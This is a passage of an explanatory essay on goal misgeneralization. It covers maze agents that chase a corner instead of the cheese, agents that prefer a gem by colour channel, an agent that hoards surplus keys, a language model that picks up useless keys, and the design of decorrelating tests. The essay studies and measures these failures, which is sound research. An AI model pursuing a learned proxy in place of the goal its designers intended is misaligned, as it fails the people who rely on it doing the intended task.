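Such an agent would fetch nearby cheese and leave distant cheese alone, without ever changing its goal.

Two findings count against this simpler account. It predicts that the number of steps to the corner should matter as much as the number of steps to the cheese, but the distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the agent's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distances should not matter at all to such an agent, since it can't walk through walls, but Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

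The evidence for that last effect is rather thin. Dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. In a fit with six distances, its published coefficient is positive, although the text describes its sign as stable. Mini and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 13 networks, trained with regions of side 3 to 15. The straight-line coefficient was zero for three networks and positive for one, while the coefficients for the number of steps to the cheese and the distance between cheese and corner were negative, as expected, in all 13. So it is fairly safe to say that the agent is less likely to go for cheese that is many steps away or far from the corner, but it is less certain whether straight-line distance to the cheese also matters.

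The agent may have goals besides the cheese and the corner. In some mazes it goes to neither, and in one of Mini and colleagues' examples it settles towards the bottom right. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post on the same work, describes how the researchers had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and had dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the agent's goals were richer than those two. The regression could not have revealed this, because it sorts runs only by whether the agent reached the cheese, so a run to the corner and a run to some third place count as the same outcome.

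### Channels that track the cheese

A mouse that walks past the cheese may not have recognized it, just as an agent that runs past a relocated coin may not have recognized the coin. Mini and colleagues looked inside the network and made some progress toward determining whether the mouse recognizes the cheese.

A layer about halfway through the network outputs 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven with high values at the location of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

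To check that the network uses this information, they copied the values of the eleven channels from one maze into another and looked at the agent's most likely next step at the decision square. That step changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the maze they copied from, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the location of the cheese, but not only that, because otherwise copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have changed nothing.

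A different measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26 per cent when they copied the eleven channels from a random maze and 0.88 per cent when they copied them from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Mini and colleagues admit that the gap between 1.26 and 0.88 per cent is smaller than they would expect if the first eleven channels only tracked the cheese.

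They could also redirect the agent without any retraining. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze and past the real cheese. To measure how well this works for a target $t$ steps away, they take the probability $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ of each correct step $a_i$ and compute the geometric mean,

$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

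In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would take ten correct steps in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, although it can recover from a wrong turn. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

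In another experiment, they recorded the values at this layer with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference while the agent played. Across 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to step towards the cheese, often behaving as if the cheese were hidden. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately. However, adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not keep it away from the corner.

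The channels respond to cheese even in parts of the maze where it never lay in training, so a general failure to recognize cheese outside the corner can't explain why this agent sometimes doesn't go to the cheese. Editing the channels also changes where the agent goes, so the location of the cheese is a cause of its behaviour and not merely correlated with it.

It is less clear that the researchers have found a goal. Any agent that sometimes acts on the position of the cheese needs a record of that position, even if it acts to avoid the cheese. The eleven channels may therefore be closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it. Whatever determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner presumably lies further along in the network, and the experiments don't locate it.

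### A yellow gem or a red line

In the second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The objects were placed at random, so their position gave no hint about the goal. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 runs, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that the agent generalizes by colour rather than by shape, and they saw the same behaviour with several random seeds.

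In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) began by repeating this experiment with the original code and noticed that the agent often could not see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, that leaves each square two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line in training.

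A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two objects vanish independently of each other. The agent then sees both in 40 per cent of runs, only the gem in another 40 per cent, only the line in 10 per cent, and neither in the remaining 10 per cent. Take an agent with no preference at all that goes for whatever it can see, and that reaches either object equally often when it sees neither. It would end up at the gem in

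$$0.40\times\tfrac12+0.40+0.10\times\tfrac12=0.65$$

of the runs. An agent that always preferred the gem would get there in $0.40+0.40+0.05=0.85$ of them. With 102 runs, the margin of error on 89 per cent is about 6 points either way. So the difference in visibility does not explain the result away, and the figure fits a strong preference for the gem. But only about 40 of the 102 runs offered the agent a real choice between two objects that it could see.

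### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game to remove these problems. They redrew the objects in pure colours and kept every maze at 5 by 5 squares, so that both objects were always visible. They also removed dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and watch more than 10 million episodes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and used average episode length to check that it was competent. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with about 96 for an agent that moves at random.

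Ramanauskas and Şimşek used an invisible object as a baseline, much like the invisible coin in CoinRun. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time. Choosing an object in 80 per cent of runs therefore counts as a full preference for it, and choosing it in 20 per cent counts as a full preference for the other. Some agents went above 80 per cent. For example, agents trained on a red line sometimes did so when the alternative was a blue or green line, as if they were avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may perceive the unfamiliar lines as walls.

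The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line against the game's usual textured backgrounds. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents preferred the green line, while others still went for the gem. Nearly all the agents remained competent. With a blue line, some were no longer competent.

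If the agents simply valued colour over shape, it should not matter whether the line is red or green, because neither is yellow. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. (These colour channels are the network's input, unlike the internal channels that track the cheese.) Yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. On a black background, the objects appear in the following channels:

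| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by using only the red channel or only the green one, and it gets the same reward either way. An agent that uses the green channel can't see a red line, so in a test with a red line and a yellow gem, it goes for the gem and seems to prefer colour. In a test with a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both, but the line looks exactly like the one from training, so it goes for the line and seems to prefer shape. An agent that uses the red channel would do the opposite in both tests.

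If this account is right, agents using the red channel should prefer the red line to the gem, but few did on textured backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the textures were responsible, because the textures' colours are unevenly spread over the three channels and could make one channel more useful than another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

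Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked whether one of an agent's choices predicts another. An agent that picks a green line over a red one presumably relies on the green channel, so it should also pick the yellow gem over a red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line ($R^2=0.56$). They call this relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. Both tests include the red line, so anything else that made an agent approach or avoid red lines would contribute to the correlation.

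The exceptions suggest that channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to prefer the line shape and, less strongly, the colour green.

A control experiment fits the explanation even less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where the line shows up only in the red channel. Since the agents had no choice of channel, they expected no goal misgeneralization. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it over a red gem. Instead, about half of them went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

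### Differences between seeds

The 100 agents in each of these groups differ only in their random seed, which also determines the training levels. With the green line, changing the seed was enough to switch an agent's preference from the line to the gem, even though the agents were equally good at the original task. Machine-learning researchers call a task underspecified when training doesn't determine differences like this.

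Langosco and colleagues had tried several seeds and found the same behaviour each time. That result was correct for the test they used, but the agents differed in a way that showed with the green line and not with the red one. Agreement between seeds on one test is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned the same goal.

To look for rare cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents on a white line against a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so it allows more ways of solving the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines, each visible in a single channel. A third had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

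The researchers used several statistical tools to search for unusual agents, so finding some was unsurprising. The individual measurements are still reliable, since 1,000 levels give a margin of error of about 3 points at most. If one agent in 512 has a preference, an experimenter who trains ten seeds has only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,500 training runs for a 95 per cent chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek wonder whether large AI models also have such outliers, but note that nobody could afford to repeat the experiment on them. Their results can't be used to estimate how common such outliers would be elsewhere.

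### What "prefers colour to shape" meant

The later work reproduced the original result that agents trained on a yellow line usually choose a yellow gem over a red line. But the test did not establish a general preference for colour. Many of the agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first group chose a green line over a yellow gem, which by the same reasoning would be a preference for shape. "Colour" and "shape" are the experimenter's categories, and a network that uses only one colour channel has no access to colour as people see it. The agent may have been able to see only one of the two objects in the test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that a more complex agent could still have a real colour or shape preference, and that objects outside toy games are rarely a pure mixture of one or two channels.

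The more recent maze agents of Brown and Young leaned towards shape overall, but which feature won depended on the training object. Their agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Their agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. They describe this with a fitted table $K$, in which $K_{ij}$ is the strength with which training on feature $j$ raises the agent's value for feature $i$. For an agent that starts with no preferences, training on a goal $g$ gives an object $x$ a value proportional to

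$$\frac{\sum_{i\in x}\sum_{j\in g}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{j\in g}K_{ij}},$$

where each sum runs over the colour and the shape of the object. The goal itself always scores 1. After training on a red cross, their fitted table gives a blue cross 0.63 and a red ring 0.25, so shape wins. After training on a red diamond, it gives a blue diamond 0.42 and a red ring 0.47, so colour wins narrowly. The order changes because the cross is by far the strongest feature in the table, while red is somewhat stronger than the diamond.

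Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects use one colour channel each, so their agents never had to choose between channels, as they would with a yellow line. That may partly explain why shape mattered more in their mazes. They trained each agent with a single seed and argue that their many similar training runs serve the same purpose as using several seeds. That is reasonable for averages over a hundred agents, but a comparison between two particular agents, such as the red-cross and red-diamond agents, might come out differently with another seed.

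## Keys and chests: reversing what is scarce

In September 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a decorrelating test that changes how many objects a level contains instead of where they lie. The agent walks through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it steps on, and stepping on a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opened chests earn a reward. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, and the test reverses this.

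Barnett hoped the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible. With chests everywhere, the agent would run into one almost every time it went from one key to the next, so it would hardly need to look for chests. He suggested keeping training episodes short enough that the agent almost never ran out of keys. In a test with many keys and few chests, such an agent would keep gathering keys and get almost no reward. Barnett compared this to people's craving for calories, which outlasted the scarcity that made it useful. A reader of his post added the opposite case of things that used to be abundant, such as sunlight, which people now miss but make little effort to get. The matching test would be to train an agent with plenty of keys and then make keys scarce.

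### When the proxy is a means to the goal

In CoinRun, the end wall happens to be next to the coin but doesn't help the agent get it. But an agent needs a key to open a chest, so even one with exactly the intended goal goes after keys. Fetching a key is therefore not evidence of a proxy goal. The test has to show whether the agent fetches keys it can't use.

Let $h$ be the number of keys the agent is carrying and $r$ the number of closed chests it can still reach. Another key is useful if $h<r$ and surplus if $h\ge r$. Take a training level with $k$ keys and $2k$ chests, all within reach. Once the agent has opened $o$ chests, it has spent $o$ keys, so

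$$h\le k-o<2k-o=r.$$

Such a level has no surplus keys. Another key is always worth having during training, so the agent never gets a chance to learn when to stop collecting them.

Langosco and colleagues also point out that, unlike in their other experiments, the proxy is not perfectly correlated with the intended goal. Even in training, the two goals sometimes favour different routes. For example, an agent that carries a key past a nearby chest to fetch a second key gets its reward later, so the reward is discounted more. They suggest that the agent may learn the proxy anyway because collecting keys is less sparse than opening chests. An agent can't open more chests than it has collected keys, so it collects keys earlier and at least as often.

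Shah and colleagues used a gridworld with monsters as another test in which the proxy is a means to an end. The agent needs shields in its training episodes. In longer episodes it should collect apples, but it keeps collecting shields. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a discussion of that work, the researchers had this mechanism in mind from the start and had to adjust the setup quite a bit to get relatively clean results. So the example shows that agents can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but it is poor evidence of how often they do.

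### What the agent did with too many keys

Langosco and colleagues built Barnett's maze by adapting a game called Heist, with two chests per key in training and two keys per chest in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The top right corner of the picture shows the keys the agent is carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests remained closed.

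Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This failure is milder than the one Barnett predicted, in which the agent would open few or no chests. The result is also purely qualitative, since they do not report how many surplus keys the agent took or how often it went for the inventory.

The paper plots the average reward, which is much lower in the test than in training. The surplus keys alone can't explain this. An agent that gathers every key before opening all the chests loses time but still collects the full reward. Either the agent must have left chests closed because it ran out of time, chased the inventory or got stuck, or the test levels must have had fewer chests to open than the training levels had keys. The paper gives the ratio of keys to chests but not how many of each there were, so the case for goal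 misgeneralization rests on watching the agent play.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues let their agents see the whole maze, and those that had trained on few or no reversed levels still carried too many keys. A reader of Barnett's post had expected the test to work better if the agent could see only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it. He argued that an agent that sees the whole maze could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would still be a good policy in the test.

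### Three keys and ten chests, then the reverse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and tested them on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests, which is 3 in both cases. It can use all 3 keys in the first kind of level, but only 3 of the 10 in the second. The episode ends when the agent opens its third chest, or after 128 steps. Opening a chest at step $s$ adds $0.999^{\,s-1}$ to the return.

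For simplicity, suppose an agent always takes five steps to reach whichever object it chooses next and crosses no others on the way. Three agents would then behave as follows.

| Agent | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Chest-seeker | Alternates keys and chests, opening chests at steps 10, 20 and 30 (return 2.94) | Does the same and leaves 7 keys behind (return 2.94) |
| "Keys first" habit | Takes 3 keys, then opens chests at steps 20, 25 and 30 (return 2.93) | Takes 10 keys, then opens chests at steps 55, 60 and 65 (return 2.83) |
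| Key-seeker | Takes 3 keys, then has no reason to do anything | Takes 10 keys, then has no reason to do anything |

The habit lowers the agent's return by only half a per cent in training, so training does little to remove it. Even in the test it lowers the return by only 4 per cent, so the number of keys the agent collects, 10 instead of 3, reveals the habit much more clearly than the score does. The score becomes more informative in a maze with objects further apart. With ten steps between objects, the agent with the habit would reach the third chest at step 130, after the episode has ended, and its return would be 1.78 compared with the chest-seeker's 2.89.

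A pure key-seeker does badly in training unless chests are so dense that it keeps running into them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore model the proxy as a mixture that rewards both keys and chests. The mixture need not contain much liking for keys. Since the third chest ends the episode, an agent that wants any of the surplus keys has to fetch them first. Each one delays the last chest by five steps, which lowers the value of that chest by

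$$1-0.999^{5}\approx 0.005.$$

So an agent that valued a key at one per cent of a chest would do best to open two chests promptly, then collect all the remaining keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues saw behaviour close to this. If their episodes end in the same way, that behaviour fits both an agent that cares almost entirely about chests and one that cares mostly about keys.

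Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in real mazes, a chest-seeker may sensibly make a short detour to pick up several keys at once if this speeds up the later chests. Surplus keys may also lie on the shortest path between chests, where collecting them requires no detour. They treat an agent that carries more than three keys as probably collecting too many. This rule is reasonable but misses some cases. For example, an agent could open two chests with its first two keys, then collect three more keys before opening the last chest. Two of its keys would be surplus, although it never carried more than three. A detour for a key when $h\ge r$ is a more exact sign of collecting too many.

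### What could explain the surplus keys

At least four explanations fit the observed result. The agent may value keys in themselves. It may have a habit of going to keys while any remain in the maze and to chests afterwards. The picture of a key may attract it wherever that picture appears. Or it may value both keys and chests. Two further tests would distinguish these explanations.

| Candidate | No keys left in the maze, some in the inventory, chests far away | One key in hand, two chests left, one of them very near and the next key far away |
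|---|---|---|
| Keys valued in themselves | Has no reason to go anywhere | Fetches the key |
| Habit of taking keys first | Goes to the chests | Fetches the key |
| Attraction to the picture of a key | Goes to the inventory display | Goes to a key or to the display |
| Keys and chests both valued | Goes to the chests | Opens the near chest first |

Removing the keys from the maze distinguishes every pair except the habit and the mixture, since both would send the agent to the chests. To distinguish those two, a level can place a chest near the agent and the next key far away. An agent that valued both chests and keys would open the chest first unless it valued keys many times as highly, whereas an agent with the habit would walk past the chest. The level needs a second closed chest because opening the only one would end the episode, which would give the mixed agent a reason to fetch the key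 first.

The agent sometimes pursued the keys shown in its inventory, which is some evidence that it is attracted to the picture of a key. But an agent that valued keys themselves would do the same if it mistook the display for more keys. Covering the display would show whether the agent still collects surplus keys without it. It probably would, since the display distracted it only occasionally.

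Another possibility is that the agent has the intended goal and cares only about opening chests, but treats every key as useful because every key was useful in training. A maze with keys and no chests would help test this, because an agent that values keys in themselves would still collect them, while one that wants them only to open chests would have nothing to gain. But the agent has never seen a maze without chests, so it may behave erratically.

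In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a different sort of agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a small grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the wrong moves, meaning those not on a shortest path to the goal, 75 per cent went towards the key. A random wrong move would bring the model closer to any particular square perhaps half the time, so this suggests that the key attracted the model, though fewer than 3 per cent of all moves were wrong.

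In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3 per cent of about a hundred runs, which is more than chance would explain if it otherwise had no preference between the paths. Arghal and colleagues also ran the grid without the key, but they don't report how often the model took the same path then, so the 67.3 per cent has no baseline. The model's success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without, a gap of about four runs that could easily be due to chance. Nobody had trained this model on mazes with scarce keys for the experiment, so its tendency to take them must have some other source, perhaps text about keys in its training data. An experimenter who finds that an agent tends to take useless keys therefore can't assume that scarcity in training was the cause.

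### Comparison with hard-coded agents

Barnett wanted to compare the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one following the best policy for collecting keys and the other the best policy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, he argued, we should be confident that it had learned the proxy. He also wanted to test it in a much larger maze than any in training, so that it could show its competence by finding its way around.

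The comparison is a good idea because it provides a baseline, much as the invisible coin does in CoinRun. Without it, an experimenter might mistake a sensible detour for two keys for an obsession with keys. Langosco and colleagues report no such comparison, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since done the harder half of the work. To find the best possible return on a level, their program checks every order in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests without reaching a chest empty-handed. For 3 keys and 10 chests, or the reverse, there are

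$$3!\times(10\times 9\times 8)\times 5=21{,}600$$

such orders, where 5 is the number of ways to interleave three keys and three chests. They used the result to measure how far their agents fell short of the best return during training, but the best order is also the route that Barnett's chest-opening agent would take.

Two hard-coded agents are too few, however. On a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent with the "keys first" habit makes the same moves as a key-seeker until it has picked up the last key. The comparison would therefore rate it as more like the key-seeker, even though it goes on to open every chest. The experimenter should write an agent for each candidate and compare the trained agent with all of them. The larger maze also has a drawback, because its size changes along with the number of keys, and either change could cause a bad result.

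### Whether surplus keys reveal an internal optimizer

Barnett wanted to produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches for ways to achieve some objective. Vlad Mikulik, who had co-written an influential paper on the subject that year, called the maze one of the best suggestions so far. But he doubted that collecting keys would be enough evidence of a mesa-optimizer if the agent's policy was too simple. He was told that this was the reason for comparing the agent with hard-coded ones.

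That reply does not really answer the objection. The comparison could show that the agent acts like a key-seeker, but a rule as simple as "step towards the nearest key" would produce much the same route without performing a search. Another reader asked why it mattered whether the agent performed a search, since goal misgeneralization is a risk either way. Mikulik answered that he would find the demonstration exciting in both cases, and only wanted to point out that it would not automatically be an example of a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues likewise write that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

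Elsewhere, Mikulik distinguishes the claim that trained agents are optimizers, which he is happy to drop, from the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward. The surplus keys are relevant only to the second claim. He still thinks that what happens inside the agent matters for predicting its behavior. If we know that a system makes decisions using some internal evaluation, we can expect it to fail where that evaluation goes wrong. If we know only that it looks like a key-collector, we can predict much less about what it will do when the maze changes again.

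The training method may matter too. Langosco and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Mikulik observes that agents trained this way are supposed to score well on an objective, but not to represent it. Other agents estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate, which he regards as a rudimentary form of optimization. He suggested comparing how coherent the two kinds of agents' preferences are. The keys-and-chests maze would suit this comparison because the experimenter can vary the number of keys and chests and see whether each agent's choices still fit a single set of values.

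## How many proxies one test eliminates

Moving the coin in CoinRun ruled out one of six candidates for the agent's goal, and the surplus keys in the maze left at least four possible explanations. How many candidates a test eliminates depends on which ones the experimenter starts with, which cues the test moves together, and how the agent responds.

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described this kind of elimination in a method for learning general rules from positive and negative examples. The method keeps a representation of every rule that fits the examples so far, called the version space, rather than picking one rule and revising it later. Each new example eliminates the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The candidate goals that survive a decorrelating test also form a version space, with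 the test levels as the examples and the agent's behaviour as the answers.

The counts that follow are original calculations about idealized agents, not published findings, except where the text names a source.

### Candidates that follow a single cue

Suppose that exactly one of $n$ cues drives the agent, that the experimenter considers all $n$ equally likely, and that the agent goes wherever its cue is. The coin is one of the cues. In the test, $k$ cues, including the coin, move together to a new place, and the other $n-k$ stay where they were. If the agent follows the coin, $k$ candidates survive. If it goes to the old place, $n-k$ survive. The chance that the driving cue is among those that moved is $k/n$, so the expected number of survivors is

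$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot k+\frac{n-k}{n}\cdot(n-k)=\frac{k^2+(n-k)^2}{n}.$$

With eight cues, moving the coin alone leaves 6.25 candidates on average. Moving four cues leaves 4, the lowest average possible for a test with two outcomes.

The average of 6.25 combines two very different results. If the agent follows the coin when nothing else has moved, only one candidate survives. If it goes to the old place, seven survive, and the experimenter has ruled out the coin but learned little about what the agent does follow. Moving the coin in CoinRun gave the second result, so Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall to distinguish between the remaining candidates.

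The formula covers only agents that go to one of the two places. If the agent dies or gets stuck on the way, the test eliminates no candidates. If it competently goes to some third place, as Mini and colleagues' maze agent sometimes did, the test eliminates every candidate on the list, so the list must have been incomplete. That maze agent also switched between the cheese and the corner, which no candidate with a single fixed cue can explain. For an agent like that, the experimenter must either use candidates that combine cues or assign probabilities to candidates instead of eliminating them outright.

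A test can also split the cues among more than two places. If groups of $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_m$ cues go to $m$ places, the expected number of surviving candidates is $\sum k_i^2/n$. Eight cues placed in pairs at four places leave two candidates, whichever place the agent chooses.

### Three tests for eight candidates

Three tests with two outcomes each can single out one of eight candidates if each cue moves in a different combination of tests. In this design, four cues move every time.

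| Cue | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the coin) | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| B | Moves | Moves | Stays |
| C | Moves | Stays | Moves |
| D | Moves | Stays | Stays |
| E | Stays | Moves | Moves |
| F | Stays | Moves | Stays |
| G | Stays | Stays | Moves |
| H | Stays | Stays | Stays |

An agent that goes to the new place in tests 1 and 3 and to the old place in test 2 must be following cue C. Each test halves the number of possible cues, from eight to four to two to one, just as binary search repeatedly halves the part of a sorted list that could contain an entry. Two tests could not identify one cue out of eight, because they have only four possible sequences of outcomes. Moving one cue at a time would take 4.4 tests on average and as many as seven.

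Cues that move together in every test have identical rows in such a table, so no result can distinguish them. They count as one cue, like the colour and shape of the coins that Shah and colleagues moved.

This also makes the share of candidates eliminated unreliable. An experimenter could replace "the end wall" on the list with "a tall object", "a grey object" and "a left-facing surface". If the agent then followed the relocated coin, the same test would eliminate three candidates instead of one.

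Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied a closely related number. In their setting, a teacher chooses examples so that any learner who sticks to rules consistent with them must end up with the right one. Let $C$ be the set of candidate rules, and let $\mathcal T(c)$ be the set of all example sequences that fit $c$ and no other rule in $C$. The teaching dimension is

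$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{\tau\in \mathcal T(c)}|\tau|,$$

the number of examples that suffices for even the hardest rule. Applied to agents, this is the number of tests that would prove to a sceptic which candidate is right, if whoever chose the tests already knew the answer. An experimenter who doesn't know the answer needs at least as many in the worst case, as Goldman and Kearns show for a learner who asks the questions.

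The teaching dimension can be very large even for a simple list. In one of their constructions, one rule gives the answer "yes" to every example, and each of its rivals gives "no" to a single example, a different one for each rival. The equivalent for tests is a list where an agent with the intended goal behaves well in all of 100 kinds of level, and an agent with any one of 100 rival goals misbehaves in just one kind, different for each rival. Each test the agent passes eliminates only one rival, so it takes 100 tests to establish that the agent has the intended goal. A single failed test, however, identifies which rival goal the agent has. If the intended goal is removed from the list, the teaching dimension falls from 100 to 1.

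Goldman and Kearns also show that finding the shortest set of examples for a given rule is as hard as the minimum cover problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Always picking the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals produces a set within a logarithmic factor of the shortest possible. All of this assumes the experimenter can build any level the design requires, which real games often don't allow.

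### Candidates that combine cues

An agent may approach only objects that have every cue in some set, such as those that are both yellow and round, or it may approach any object that has at least one cue in the set, such as anything yellow or round. Four cues form $2^4-1=15$ non-empty sets, so there are 15 rules of the form "all of these cues" and 15 of the form "any of these cues". If the four cues always appear together or not at all in training, all of these rules fit.

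The experimenter then offers the agent an object that lacks one cue or has only one cue. The table gives the number of rules that remain after each test.

| Test and response | "All of these cues" | "Any of these cues" |
|---|---|---|
| One cue removed, agent still goes | 7 | 14 |
| One cue removed, agent no longer goes | 8 | 1 |
| One cue alone, agent goes | 1 | 8 |
| One cue alone, agent doesn't go | 14 | 7 |

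If yellow is the missing cue, an agent with an "all" rule still goes only if its rule does not include yellow, which leaves the 7 non-empty sets of the other three cues. An agent with an "any" rule still goes unless yellow was its only cue, so 14 rules survive. If yellow is the only cue present, the object satisfies one "all" rule, the one that requires only yellow, and the 8 "any" rules that include yellow.

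The two families therefore need opposite tests. An experimenter who removes each of the four cues in turn can identify an "all" rule exactly, because the agent stops going to the object whenever a required cue is missing. The experimenter learns very little from the same four tests if the agent follows an "any" rule with two or more cues, because the agent goes to the object every time and 11 of the 15 "any" rules remain possible.

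Cues are redundant for an agent when each is enough by itself to produce the behavior. Removing one cue at a time does not reveal their influence, because another sufficient cue always remains. Someone who removed yellow, then restored it and removed roundness, might conclude that the agent cared about neither, even though it would ignore an object that lacked both.

Goldman and Kearns prove a matching result about "all" rules. If a rule requires $r$ of $n$ cues, the shortest proof of it takes $\min(r+1,\,n)$ examples. The first is an object with only the $r$ required cues. Since the rule accepts this object, none of the other cues can be necessary. Each remaining object lacks exactly one required cue, and the rule rejects it. With four cues, the worst case takes four examples, so no experimenter can do better in that case than by removing each cue in turn. The theorem also holds for "any"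 rules if presence and absence are swapped.

An experimenter usually doesn't know which family a rule belongs to. The four single-cue rules belong to both families, so there are 26 rules in all. Testing the same cue both ways divides them as follows.

| Object without the cue | Object with only the cue | Surviving rules | Role of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | Agent goes | 7 | Enough, but not necessary |
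| Agent goes | Agent doesn't go | 11 | Plays no part |
| Agent doesn't go | Agent doesn't go | 7 | Necessary, but not enough |
| Agent doesn't go | Agent goes | 1 | The only cue that matters |

A removal test alone would not distinguish the first two rows. However, an object with only one cue is less like the training objects than an object with one cue missing, so the agent is more likely to fail for lack of competence when shown one cue alone.

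### Redundant shortcuts in image classifiers

The clearest experimental example of redundancy comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category. A "shortcut" in this field is an unintended rule that works in training, such as recognizing an object by its usual background. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a data set called UrbanCars to study two shortcuts at once. Each picture has a car pasted onto the centre of a background, with another object on the right. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. In training, 95 per cent of urban cars appear in urban scenes such as alleys, and 95 per cent have an urban object such as a fire hydrant beside them. Country cars mostly appear on forest or field roads and mostly have animals such as cows beside them.

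The two shortcuts are independent within each class. Both match the car in $0.95^2=90.25$ per cent of the training pictures, exactly one fails to match in 9.5 per cent, and both fail in 0.25 per cent. The cues are not perfectly correlated, unlike the coin and the wall in CoinRun, so training contains a few pictures that penalize each shortcut.

An ordinarily trained network was 97.6 per cent accurate on pictures mixed in these proportions. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The two separate losses add up to only 26.5 points, so testing each cue separately would have badly underestimated how much the network depended on the pair.

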